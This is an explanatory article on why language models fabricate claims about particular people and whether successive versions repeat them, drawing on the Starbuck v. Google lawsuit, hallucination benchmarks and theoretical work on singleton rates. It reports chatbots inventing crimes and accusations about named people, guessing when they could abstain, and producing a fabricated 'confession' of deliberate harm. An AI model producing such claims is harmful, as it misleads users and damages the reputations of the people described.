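# Why language models keep making false claims about particular people, version after version

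## What is a fabricated claim about a person, and what would it mean for one to persist?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models, and people use them to look up job applicants, local politicians or themselves. Some answers include invented crimes, publications, employers or relatives. This is usually called hallucination or confabulation. Developers replace their models often, sometimes several times a year, and someone who has complained about a falsehood in one model may find the same falsehood or a new one in its successor. Which one they find depends partly on how developers build a model and what they carry over to the next.

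### How developers build an assistant

To assemble training text, developers collect public web pages with crawlers (programs that download pages automatically), take existing collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and add licensed material, some user conversations, work by hired specialists, and synthetic data, which is text that other models generated. A statement about a person can enter the training text because somebody once put it on a public page, and filtering can then remove it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes filters against sites that aggregate personal information, further filtering to reduce personal data, and the removal of duplicates. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that they strip personally identifiable information from the training text for Apertus, a fully open Swiss family of models,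 and that when a site's owner opts out of crawling, they also discard older copies of its pages. Such filters select text by source and type, not truth, so they can remove an accurate biography along with a false accusation.

Next comes pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts the collected text well. The first Apertus models trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in this stage. The finished model does not look anything up in that text. Anthropic tells its users that its models do not store text like a database and cannot access the original training data after training. A statement about a person remains in the model roughly as a tendency to produce certain words after that person's name.

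A pretrained model can make a false statement by repeating an error in its training text or by producing a falsehood that appears nowhere in that text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly general conditions, the ordinary pretraining objective leads to errors even when every sentence in the corpus is true, and rarely mentioned facts are especially prone to them. Some developers limit copying. In training Apertus, Xu and colleagues ignore the prediction target at a random subset of positions, which keeps the model from memorizing passages. This makes it harder for the model to repeat an accusation word for word, but probably does little to stop it from inventing one.

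Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. The developer shows it examples of good answers and then rewards it for better ones. The examples, some of which other models wrote, can introduce statements about people, but post-training has a larger effect on how the model responds when it has little information. Rewards can favour abstention, meaning an answer such as "I don't know", or a confident guess. OpenAI trains its models to avoid responding to requests for private or sensitive information about individuals, which blocks some true claims as well as some false ones. There is no clear line between pretraining and post-training, and developers call an intermediate phase midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) gives a working definition of it as a phase that mixes general text with more specialised and instruction-formatted material.

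Many assistants can also search the web before they answer. The product fetches pages and gives them to the model along with the user's question, which is known as search grounding. Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024) described two separate OpenAI crawlers, one for training data and one for ChatGPT's search function, whose results the company does not use to train its foundation models. A claim about a person can therefore reach users through search even if no model was trained on the page it came from. An accurate page may replace a wrong guess, but a page may also be false or be about someone else with the same name.

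The last layer is the product around the model, which includes standing instructions, filters that stop certain questions or answers, and lists of names or topics to avoid. A filter changes what users see without changing the model's weights. The product and the model are separable, since one model can serve several products. Anthropic, for instance, described Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model. A company can also change an assistant's answers about a person overnight without training anything.

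*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) looks for causes of hallucination at every stage of development, ending with inference, when the finished model produces an answer. At that stage the software usually picks each word at random from a range of likely ones, so the same question can produce different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all of them wrong.

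### What a new model inherits

A model generation is a newly trained model that replaces an earlier one. Developers can produce one in at least two ways, one of which is to continue training the earlier model's weights. Xu and colleagues made Apertus 1.5 this way from Apertus 1.0, training the smaller model on about 4 trillion further tokens and the larger on about 2 trillion, with a revised data mixture and new post-training. The new models started with whatever tendencies the old weights held, and further training may or may not have overwritten them.

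OpenAI took the other route. It states in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior one, and it describes GPT-5.2 the same way in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026). A claim stored in the weights of GPT-5.2 should therefore not have passed directly into GPT-6 Astra. But the two models' training sources overlap. Both trained on text from Common Crawl. OpenAI's own crawled material ran from about 2018 to August 2025 for GPT-5.2 and from about March 2013 to May 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, which covers the whole GPT-5.2 period. OpenAI also generated synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so claims in older models' output could have passed into the newer one. None of this proves that any particular page about a particular person went into both models, but it does show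 that a model trained anew is not necessarily trained on different material.

Anthropic's practice looks similar from the outside. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl, Anthropic's own crawl from March 2024 to July 2026, and synthetic data that came partly from Anthropic models not on the market.

When a false claim turns up in two generations of a model, shared training data is a reasonable guess, but people outside the company usually cannot check it. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases with downloadable weights against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. Of 24 pairs of neighbouring releases within the same families, disclosure shrank in 11 and grew in six. Meta named the data sources of its first Llama model and gave their proportions, but its later Llama reports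 contain no equivalent breakdown. Islam and Zaman warn that a shared family name does not establish that the same data or procedures still apply.

The product layer changes separately from the model. A developer can place an old filter in front of a new model, rewrite it, or forget it.

### What counts as fabricated

A fabricated claim is a specific false statement about a real person that a model produces without a source that supports it. This definition requires the claim to be both false and unsupported, but researchers disagree about which of the two makes an output a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the output with the model's training data and the user's input, so a correct guess can still count as a hallucination, while a falsehood supported anywhere in the training data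 does not.

An invented person makes the boundaries of fabrication easier to see. Ottoline Vrask is a surveyor in the town of Pell Harbour, both fictional, and she has never broken the law. If she changed jobs in 2025 and a model trained on text from 2024 still gives her old employer, its claim is outdated rather than fabricated. Bang and colleagues make the same point with a model whose training data ended in September 2023. It names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games, which is wrong after Paris 2024 but consistent with its training data.

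Suppose next that a local newspaper once confused Vrask with someone else and wrongly printed that she had paid a fine. A model that repeats this is reproducing its source's error. Kalai and colleagues call such errors "garbage in, garbage out". The harm to Vrask may be just as great, but this error has a source page that someone can find and correct, while a fabricated claim in the strict sense has none.

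The false claim may also come from the user. Someone types "Why did Ottoline Vrask go to prison?" and the assistant supplies a reason. The user introduced the prison sentence, but the assistant fabricates any details it adds about the court and the year. Xu and colleagues tested for something close to this before releasing Apertus 1.5, by asking about nonexistent lawsuits against private persons. The models rejected the premise almost every time, except in Serbian, the one low-resource language in the test. A model can evidently reject a false premise in one language and accept it in another, so it is worth recording how the question was asked.

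The "without a source" part of the definition is hard to verify in practice, because hardly anyone can search the training data of a commercial model. An investigator who searches the public web and finds nothing has good grounds for calling a claim fabricated, but it could still have come from a deleted page or a private dataset. Search-grounded answers are easier to check, because the assistant often links to the pages it used. If a linked page names Vrask as a witness and the answer calls her the defendant, the source does not support the claim.

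### The same claim, a new claim, a hidden claim

Suppose an investigator asks three successive versions of a model the same neutral question, "Who is Ottoline Vrask, the surveyor from Pell Harbour?", 100 times each. Vrask and the counts below are made up, and in this example she has never embezzled anything.

| What the investigator queried | "Embezzled harbour funds" (false) | Other false claims | No false claim |
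|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 62 | 8 | 30 |
| Version 2 | 2 | 61 | 37 |
| Version 3, as users see it | 0 | 1 | 99 |
| Version 3, without filter or search | 55 | 9 | 36 |

Version 2 is a case of renewed fabrication, in which a later model makes different false claims about the same person. Its 61 other falsehoods might include an arson, a plagiarised thesis and a dead husband, each in no more than a few answers. Anyone who searched the answers only for the word "embezzled" would see the count fall from 62 to 2 and report a success, but the number of answers containing any falsehood fell only from 70 to 63.

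With the filter and search switched off, version 3 repeats the embezzlement claim in 55 answers, though to the public the problem appears fixed. This is an exact recurrence, meaning that a later model makes the same false claim about the same person. It is also a hidden claim, one that the model still produces but the product keeps from users. A claim can be both because recurrence is a relation between models, while hiding is a relation between a model and the product around it. Hidden claims matter because they can still reach people. The same model may be available through another company's app, or the filter may miss a misspelt name. An investigator who compared version 3 only with version 2 would also mistake the embezzlement claim for a new one.

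Asking each version only once is a poor way to detect any of this. If someone asks version 1 and the unfiltered version 3 once each, the chance that both answers contain the embezzlement claim is 0.62 × 0.55, or about 34 percent, so they would miss a real exact recurrence about two times out of three.

The distinction determines what needs explaining. If the same claim recurs exactly, we need to explain why both versions generated that particular falsehood about Vrask out of all the possible ones. The same page may have been in both training sets, another person with a similar name may really have embezzled harbour funds, or version 1's answers may have been posted online and included in version 3's training data. A match deserves more weight the more specific it is. Two models that pick birthdays evenly at random have a 1 in 365 chance of agreeing, while two that answer yes or no at random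 will agree half the time.

However, real guesses are not spread evenly over the possible answers. One of the three wrong birthdays that Kalai and colleagues collected was the first of January, which looks a lot like a default. Embezzlement may be the default crime for anyone who works near public money, so two models could agree on it without a common source about Vrask. The investigator can check by asking the models about other invented surveyors. If they describe half of them as embezzlers too, the claim has little to do with her.

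Renewed fabrication needs much less explanation. Kalai and colleagues asked three models from different companies for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and each produced a different wrong title with a different wrong year. An explanation has to cover only why the models kept guessing when they could have abstained, not where each title came from. A person misdescribed in this way has no source page to get corrected.

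## What evidence is there that later models repeat false claims about the same people?

Most of the public evidence comes from people who found a false claim about themselves, complained, and kept checking. One of the most detailed records is the complaint in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), a defamation suit that Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and conservative activist, filed in Delaware in October 2025. He alleges that the output of Google's AI products had attributed invented crimes and associations to him for nearly two years.

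In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July 2026. On such a motion, a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and asks only whether he could possibly win, so Adams did not find that any of the alleged events took place. She wrote that she did not mean to agree with the allegations, and left their truth to be settled after discovery, when the two sides obtain evidence from each other. She also noted that Google does not contend that the statements about Starbuck are true.

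### What Google's models allegedly produced

Google opened Bard, its first public chatbot built on a large language model, to early users in March 2023. Starbuck alleges that in December 2023 he found Bard falsely describing him as an admirer of a white supremacist and citing nonexistent articles, videos and books. He posted about it on X on 13 December, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. On 8 February 2024 Google combined Bard with its newer Gemini under the Gemini name. Starbuck posted again two weeks later. His lawyers sent Google legal notices on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He is suing over 22 later outputs, produced between 14 August and 17 October.

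Adams calls all of Google's products "Google AI" for simplicity, so it is hard to tell which model produced what. Starbuck's complaint is more specific.

| Product that Starbuck names | Dates | Outputs he is suing over | False claims he alleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | Late 2023 | 0 | Admired a white supremacist |
| Gemma | 14–21 August 2025 | 15 | Sexual misconduct, stalking, a conviction, taking part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 |
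| Gemini | 26 August–9 October 2025 | 6 | Sexual misconduct, a criminal record, taking part in the riot |
| "Google AI", model not given | 17 October 2025 | 1 | A shooting |

None of the 22 outputs repeats the 2023 claim. If the allegations are accurate, the 2025 models made up new false claims rather than repeating Bard's exactly. However, Starbuck also lists other false statements without giving dates or models, including "association with extremist figures". If a 2025 model produced that one, something close to the Bard claim did recur, but the complaint does not give enough detail to tell.

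Some false claims recur in the 2025 outputs. Four of the 22 falsely place Starbuck at the Capitol riot, three from Gemma and one from Gemini. He alleges he was in Tennessee that day. Both models also cited a *Rolling Stone* article about him that does not exist, and both dated an invented accusation of sexual abuse to November 2023, though with different accusers.

Some of the overlap may be coincidence. A fictional accuser called Jessica appears in outputs from both Gemma and Gemini, probably just because the name is common, and her story differs nearly every time. The riot may also be a default, since it is an obvious guess about a conservative activist, but nobody has reported testing this by asking the same models about other activists. The shared month, November 2023, is harder to explain this way because there is no obvious reason to pick it.

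But Google offered Gemma and Gemini at the same time, not as successive generations, so a match between them is evidence of errors that two related models share and little evidence of what a replacement model inherits. Starbuck had also sued Meta six months earlier over a chatbot that falsely placed him at the riot, according to Claims Journal. News coverage of that suit put his name next to the riot months before Gemma and Gemini did. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), a post on a law professors' blog, describes the Meta case as apparently involving a different model and largely different hallucinations.

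### What could explain the record other than persistence

The biggest gap in the evidence is the prompts. Starbuck's complaint quotes only one question in full from the 2025 conversations, which asked whether he had been accused of sexual assault, and describes a few others, including how many victims he had and whether he was in the Epstein files. Answers to leading questions like these don't reliably show what a model would tell someone who simply asked who Starbuck is.

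When prompts are undisclosed, a false claim can also seem to recur because a user supplied it. Suppose a user sees Gemma cite a nonexistent magazine article and then asks Gemini what that article alleged. Gemini may well treat the article as real, so the two outputs will match even though Gemini would never have invented the article without that prompt. This could explain the *Rolling Stone* article and even November 2023, but we don't know whether it does without the chat logs.

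No one outside the case knows how many questions it took to get the false answers. The complaint lists them but gives no count of the harmless ones. Even if a model made a false claim in only 2 percent of its answers about a person, someone who asked 100 separate questions would have an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one.

Gemma is an open model whose weights developers can download and build on, while most people know Gemini as a consumer app. Hot Air's *David vs Goliath* (2025) quotes a Google spokesman drawing this distinction in response to the suit. Fifteen of the 22 outputs came from Gemma. Bard was a consumer chatbot, so comparing it with Gemma confuses a change of generation with a change of product. Comparing Bard with Gemini is cleaner, but it leaves six outputs, or seven if the last one also came from Gemini.

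A second complaint about Gemma suggests that a false claim from that model is weak evidence that Gemini will make the same claim. Senator Marsha Blackburn (2025), in a letter to Google's chief executive, objected that Gemma had falsely linked her to a rape accusation that nobody has made. She reported that the same question put to Gemini produced no such claim. She took this as proof that Google knew how to prevent the problem and had released Gemma without the safeguards. The difference may instead be due to Gemini's larger size, a search tool or chance, since she describes only one query.

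Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, after Blackburn's first complaint. VentureBeat's *Developers beware* quotes the company's explanation that it never intended Gemma as a consumer tool, and reports that developers could still reach the model through Google's programming interface. Blackburn pointed out that developers had already built the downloaded weights into hundreds of applications. A false claim from an open model can therefore persist simply because people keep running the old version, even if later models don't inherit the claim.

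The third problem is a gap in time. Adams observed that the complaint is vague about the period between February 2024 and 31 July 2025, and that it is unclear what false information, "if any", Google's products gave out then. Google replaced its Gemini models more than once in those 17 months. The falsehoods may have continued throughout, stopped and started again, or changed with each version. The two legal notices might fill part of the gap, since they predate all 22 outputs, but neither side gave them to the court. If they list some of the same claims, they would show that those claims were already appearing before August 2025, but not which model made them.

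Press reports are little help in establishing which model made which claim. Claims Journal's account of the ruling attributes the false sexual assault accusations to Bard, whereas Starbuck attributes them to Gemma and Gemini. A reader who relied on Claims Journal would think that one old chatbot made all the false claims.

### Google's reply, and whether an old warning counts

ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* reports that a Google spokesperson said most of the claims related to Bard hallucinations that the company had addressed in 2023, and that a creative enough user can get a chatbot to say something misleading. The first point does not fit the complaint, in which all 22 outputs date from 2025 and Starbuck attributes none of them to Bard. The 2023 claim is not among those outputs, which is consistent with Google having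 fixed it, but the newer models may simply have had no tendency to make it.

Brittain (2025), in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*, reports Google's argument in court that Starbuck deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate and could not name anyone who was actually misled. Google also objected that he had not disclosed his exact prompts, according to Dataconomy. That objection is Google's best point on the question in this section. Starbuck's lawyer called Google's argument "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming".

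Starbuck relies partly on text the chatbots generated about themselves. Gemini generated statements that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage his reputation and that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams declined to rule out either statement before discovery. Both are very weak evidence of what caused the chatbots' claims about him, because a language model does not ordinarily have access to its developer's motives or to a count of its users, and it can fabricate a confession just as it can fabricate a crime. Starbuck himself alleges that in 2023 Bard generated a false statement that Google had apologised to him.

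The part of the ruling most relevant to successive models concerns notice. Both sides agree for now that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must eventually prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He argues that his posts about Bard in 2023 and 2024 help show this, but those posts concerned an older product and claims he is not suing over.

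Adams acknowledged both points and still refused to disregard the posts. She had seen no binding precedent for ignoring such a warning, and she reasoned that Bard and Gemini "may share a defamatory design" because Google had combined them. She left open how strong this evidence is. Her reasoning about the design is a legal inference about what is possible, and no technical finding supports it. Two products can merge under one name without the new model reusing any of the old one's weights.

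She gave more attention to the legal notices of 2025, and used them to distinguish *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case that Google had cited. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after discovery, partly because Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the particular output would probably be false. Starbuck alleges that he told Google about the problem before the outputs appeared. If that argument survives to trial, a complaint about one model could become evidence against the company when a later model makes false claims about the same person.

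### Error rates on questions about people

A plaintiff's log cannot show how common it is for later models to repeat false claims about the same people. Developers' tests come closer to measuring this, but they cover how often a model is wrong about people in general. High error rates in two successive models therefore show that fabrication continues, but not that the second model repeats the first one's claims.

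The best-known test of this kind is PersonQA, an internal OpenAI set of questions about people based on publicly available facts. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, published in April 2025, reported results for three reasoning models, which generate intermediate working before they answer. The hallucination rate rose from 16 percent for o1 to 33 percent for its successor o3, and was 48 percent for the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI expected a small model to know less and hallucinate more. It explained o3's result by saying that the model makes more claims overall, so it gets more right and more wrong, but added that the cause needed more research. The programmer Simon Willison remarked that OpenAI did not seem to have shared further details of the test.

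SimpleQA, a public set of short factual questions that is not limited to people, shows abstention more clearly. The table gives results from both tests. The GPT-4.5 figures come from Anand's list of published scores.

| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | GPT-4.5 | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
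| SimpleQA | o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The last column for PersonQA is calculated by subtraction, which assumes that OpenAI calculated both rates over all the questions. That seems likely, because rates calculated over only the answered questions would add up to 100 percent. If so, o1 left more than a third of the questions unanswered and o3 fewer than a tenth. Guessing more often doesn't fully explain o3's higher rate of false answers, because o3 was wrong on about 36 percent of the questions it answered, compared with about 25 percent for o1. Part of that difference may be because o3 attempted harder questions that o1 would have skipped.

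The last two rows show how much abstention can change between generations. Kalai and colleagues point out that o4-mini got slightly more questions right than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it almost never abstained and was wrong nearly three times as often. The newer model made fewer errors because it usually abstained instead of guessing.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports results from a different test of facts about people, FActScore, in which models write biographies of notable individuals. OpenAI had o3 split each biography into separate claims and check them against the web. When the models could not search, 24.2 percent of claims by o3 were false, compared with 3.7 percent for gpt-5-thinking, which replaced it, according to the chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. With search, the rates fell to 5.7 and 1.0 percent, according to the chart *Average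 Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

That is a large improvement in a single generation, but not every model improved. The faster model gpt-5-main had a slightly higher error rate on biographies without search than GPT-4o, which it replaced (6.9 percent against 5.6). Even at 3.7 percent per claim, a biography containing 30 claims would have about a two in three chance of including at least one false one, if the errors were independent. They probably cluster in the biographies of less famous people, so the risk is lower for a well-known person and higher for an obscure one.

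The newest figures are less specific to people. *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, by karozieminski, reports hallucination rates from the spring of 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. The rates were 86 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Each rate is the share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering in part. GPT-5.5 therefore abstained or answered in part on about 14 percent of those questions, and Claude Opus 4.7 on about 64 percent. A year after o3, one of the leading models still usually gave a wrong answer when it could not give a correct one.

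### The closest thing to a test of recurrence

OpenAI has since begun to test new models on conversations in which users flagged factual errors by earlier models. For *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the company removed identifying details from these conversations, ran them again on the new models, and used an automated grader with web access to look for errors. The share of false claims was roughly 60 percent lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant, and roughly 30 percent lower for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna.

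In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) went further by reporting both whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the specific error that the user had flagged. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The improvement was greatest when the models had little time to reason.

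So at least one developer measures exact recurrence before a release. There are reasons to be cautious about the result, mainly how OpenAI picks the questions. If two models are each wrong on 10 percent of all questions, but on different ones, then on a test made up only of the first model's failures, the first would fail nearly everything and the second would look like a huge improvement, though the two are equally accurate overall. OpenAI drew its conversations from users of "prior models". If those include GPT-5.6 Sol, some of the gap between Sol and Astra comes from this effect.

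The test also covers factual errors of every kind, and claims about people may behave differently. They may be under-represented, too. If removing identifying details takes out the names of the people under discussion as well as the user's own, the test cannot include usable false claims about named people. And users can flag only the errors they notice, while someone who looks up a stranger usually has no way of knowing that the answer is false. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, complained more generally to Fortune that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI performed its evaluations (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026).

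No known published study tracks individual false claims about named people from one model version to the next, though a systematic search of academic work might find one.

### Why reported cases mislead

Counting cases like Starbuck's can't replace such a study, because claims that disappear with a new model rarely make news. Someone who finds a false accusation in March has little reason to sue or call a reporter if it is gone in June, but if they find it again, they have a news story and possibly a legal claim.

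Publicized cases can badly overstate how often false claims persist. Suppose that a model makes false claims about 1,000 people and that its replacement repeats them for only 100. If 20 of those 100 people go public, along with 9 of the other 900, the claims will have persisted in 69 percent of the publicized cases, although the true rate is 10 percent.

Cases where a model did not repeat a false claim tend to become public only when someone mentions them while making another point. Blackburn and Starbuck each reported one, but neither was trying to record how often models get it right. Blackburn argued that Google could have prevented Gemma's false claim, and mentioned in support that Gemini had not repeated it. Starbuck's complaint describes a woman asking him about assault accusations that Google's AI had invented, and says he showed her on his phone that other companies' chatbots did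 not produce them. He included the episode to show that strangers were reading the false claims.

The record is also biased in the other direction, because it omits an unknown number of false claims that later models did repeat. Starbuck and Blackburn are public figures with lawyers, staff and a reason to keep asking chatbots about themselves. A person without a public profile may never learn what one version of a model produces about them, let alone the next.

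## Why do models invent facts about people who are rarely written about?

Suppose Ottoline Vrask, the fictional surveyor, appears on only two pages of a model's training text, a staff list and the minutes of a harbour meeting. The pages give her job and her employer, but not her birthday, her degree or her children's names. If someone asks for one of these missing facts, the model has no information about it, but it has learned in detail how people's birthdays, degrees and families are usually written about. Whether it invents an answer depends partly on statistics and partly on what its developer rewarded in training.

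### Generating true statements is harder than recognising them

The statistical argument goes back to Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They distinguish systematic facts, such as arithmetic, which a model can work out from rules, from arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, which it can't. They proved that a calibrated model will generate false statements of the arbitrary kind at a certain minimum rate, even if its training text contains no errors.

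A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days when she predicts a 30 percent chance of rain. A language model is calibrated in this sense if statements it gives a certain probability appear about that often in real text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because a model whose probabilities are consistently too high or too low could predict text better just by rescaling them.

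In 2025 Kalai and colleagues connected the result to an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Half of the statements in this imaginary test are valid ones from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| possible errors, the model accepts a statement when it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues proved that

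error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where the error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration. More exactly, δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text that those statements make up.

A model fails the test when it accepts an error or rejects a valid statement. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but a model that accepts one also generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate in generated text as to the error rate on the test. Rejecting valid statements causes generated errors less directly. A calibrated model must give the statements below the threshold as much total probability as they have in real text. Each valid one gets at most 1/|E|, so together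 they can take up only a little of that total, and the rest goes to errors.

For example, if the training text doesn't contain a person's birthday, the model may give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Because 364 of the dates are wrong, the threshold is 1/364, and every date's probability falls just below it. The model therefore rejects all the dates, including the right one. The right date is the only valid statement, and valid statements make up half of the test, so the model misclassifies 50 percent. Doubling that and subtracting 1/364 gives an error rate of at least 99.7 percent, which is how often a random guess at a birthday is wrong.

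### The singleton rate

To predict an overall error rate, one also needs to know how often a model will face a question that its training text does not answer. Alan Turing devised an estimate for problems of this kind. The chance that the next item in a sample will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items that have appeared exactly once. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. For birthdays, it is the number of people whose birthday the training text gives exactly once, divided by N, the total number of birthday mentions. They proved that with a probability of at least 99 percent,

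error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any of the questions, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with N in it allows for chance, since the training text is only a sample of what people write.

The singleton rate is the number of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text, divided by the total number of birthday mentions, not by the number of people. Suppose the text includes the birthdays of 1,000 people, 200 of them once and the other 800 five times each. There are then 4,200 mentions, and the singleton rate is 4.8 percent. It would be 20 percent if there were 1,000 mentions, for example 200 birthdays that appear once and 800 mentions of the birthdays of a hundred better-known people.

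Even then the formula gives no useful minimum, because the correction for chance is far too large in such a small sample. The table is for a constant singleton rate of 20 percent and perfect calibration.

| Birthday mentions (N) | Correction for chance | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 242 percentage points | None |
| 1,000,000 | 11.8 percentage points | 7.7% |
| 100,000,000 | 1.5 percentage points | 18.0% |

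The minimum error rate rises above zero only at about 330,000 mentions. Kalai and colleagues simplify the result by saying that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, one should expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of them. This summary is fair for a very large corpus but not for a thousand people. They also describe a calibrated algorithm that would err at most 20.1 percent of the time with 100 million mentions, so with large samples it is possible to come close to the minimum.

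In this argument, the model's errors fall on people whose birthdays it never saw. A model with a perfect memory would get the 200 birthdays that appear once right, and those birthdays only help to estimate how often people with unseen birthdays come up. For Vrask, what matters is how often each fact about her appears, not how often her name does. The model could learn her employer from the staff list, but it can only guess her birthday.

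### What the bound assumes

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text has no errors, that each answer can be written in only one way, and that the answers follow no pattern, so one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. They also assume that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. But users often look up job applicants and neighbours, who rarely appear in text, so real error rates may well be higher than the bound.

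The assumption that there is no pattern fits some claims about people much better than others. Most people have no criminal record, and a model could in principle learn that "none" is nearly always the right answer. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a model to invent an embezzlement. A more likely explanation is that pretraining reflects what people write rather than what is true of most people. Hardly any web page mentions that a surveyor has never embezzled anything, while pages that begin to describe a trial usually go on to name a crime. Kalai and Vempala similarly point out that sentences ending in an admission of ignorance are rare in training text, so a model that has started a sentence about someone is unlikely to finish it that way.

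Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with questions about Kalai himself. His birthday is in autumn, but none of DeepSeek-V3's three guesses fell in that season. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama also invented titles for his dissertation. DeepSeek placed it at Harvard and Llama at MIT, but GPT-4o correctly placed it at Carnegie Mellon and missed the year by one. GPT-4o apparently had some information about him and still invented the title.

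However, the dissertation is an imperfect example of the bound because academic work usually appears in several places, such as the author's CV, a university page and indexes. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that appear more than once. They suggest that models invent references for another reason, such as limited capacity to store so many titles. A few questions about one computer scientist also can't show how often models get people wrong.

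### What the bound leaves open

The bound covers how often a pretrained model makes errors, not which errors it makes. Having little text about a person is therefore, by itself, a reason to expect later versions to invent facts about them again, but not to repeat the same false ones.

A model can also escape the bound by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They describe a simple program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it would predict text terribly, so its δ is very large. Post-training moves models some way in this direction. Kalai and Vempala cite OpenAI's measurements, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

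Adding examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not be enough to stop models from inventing facts, because the singleton rate already leaves out mentions that give no answer, and the bound still holds for the rest.

Das and Srivastava (2026) showed in *Innovation* that giving up calibration does not necessarily prevent hallucination either. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's basic assumptions, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, because nothing in the training data distinguishes true unseen statements from false ones. A developer therefore has to make the model less likely to produce new claims, and making it a worse predictor in some other way won't help. The result assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true,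 which is reasonable for birthdays but not for education, since a surveyor probably studied surveying.

### How closely accuracy follows repetition

Outsiders can't search commercial training data, so for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained their own models on data in which they controlled how often facts were repeated. Each fact was a film record listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. The models were very simple and chose each item based on the previous one. Each model trained on 10,000 records and then generated another 10,000.

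As the share of facts that appeared only once (the singleton rate) rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false records rose in a roughly straight line from about 0 to about 50 percent. The direction fits the theory, but the singleton rate was a poor forecast of the actual error rate. The two rates can differ this much because the theory's lower bound on errors subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. The exact relationship varied so much between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns didn't try to turn it into a formula.

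They also fine-tuned larger language models on biographical text, which is closer to the problem of false claims about real people. Hallucination again fell when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. Repeating as little as 5 percent of the training examples also reduced hallucination by up to 40 percent, without making the models less accurate. The effect was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. Repetition seems to work by making a model overconfident in the text it was trained on, which leaves less probability for new combinations.

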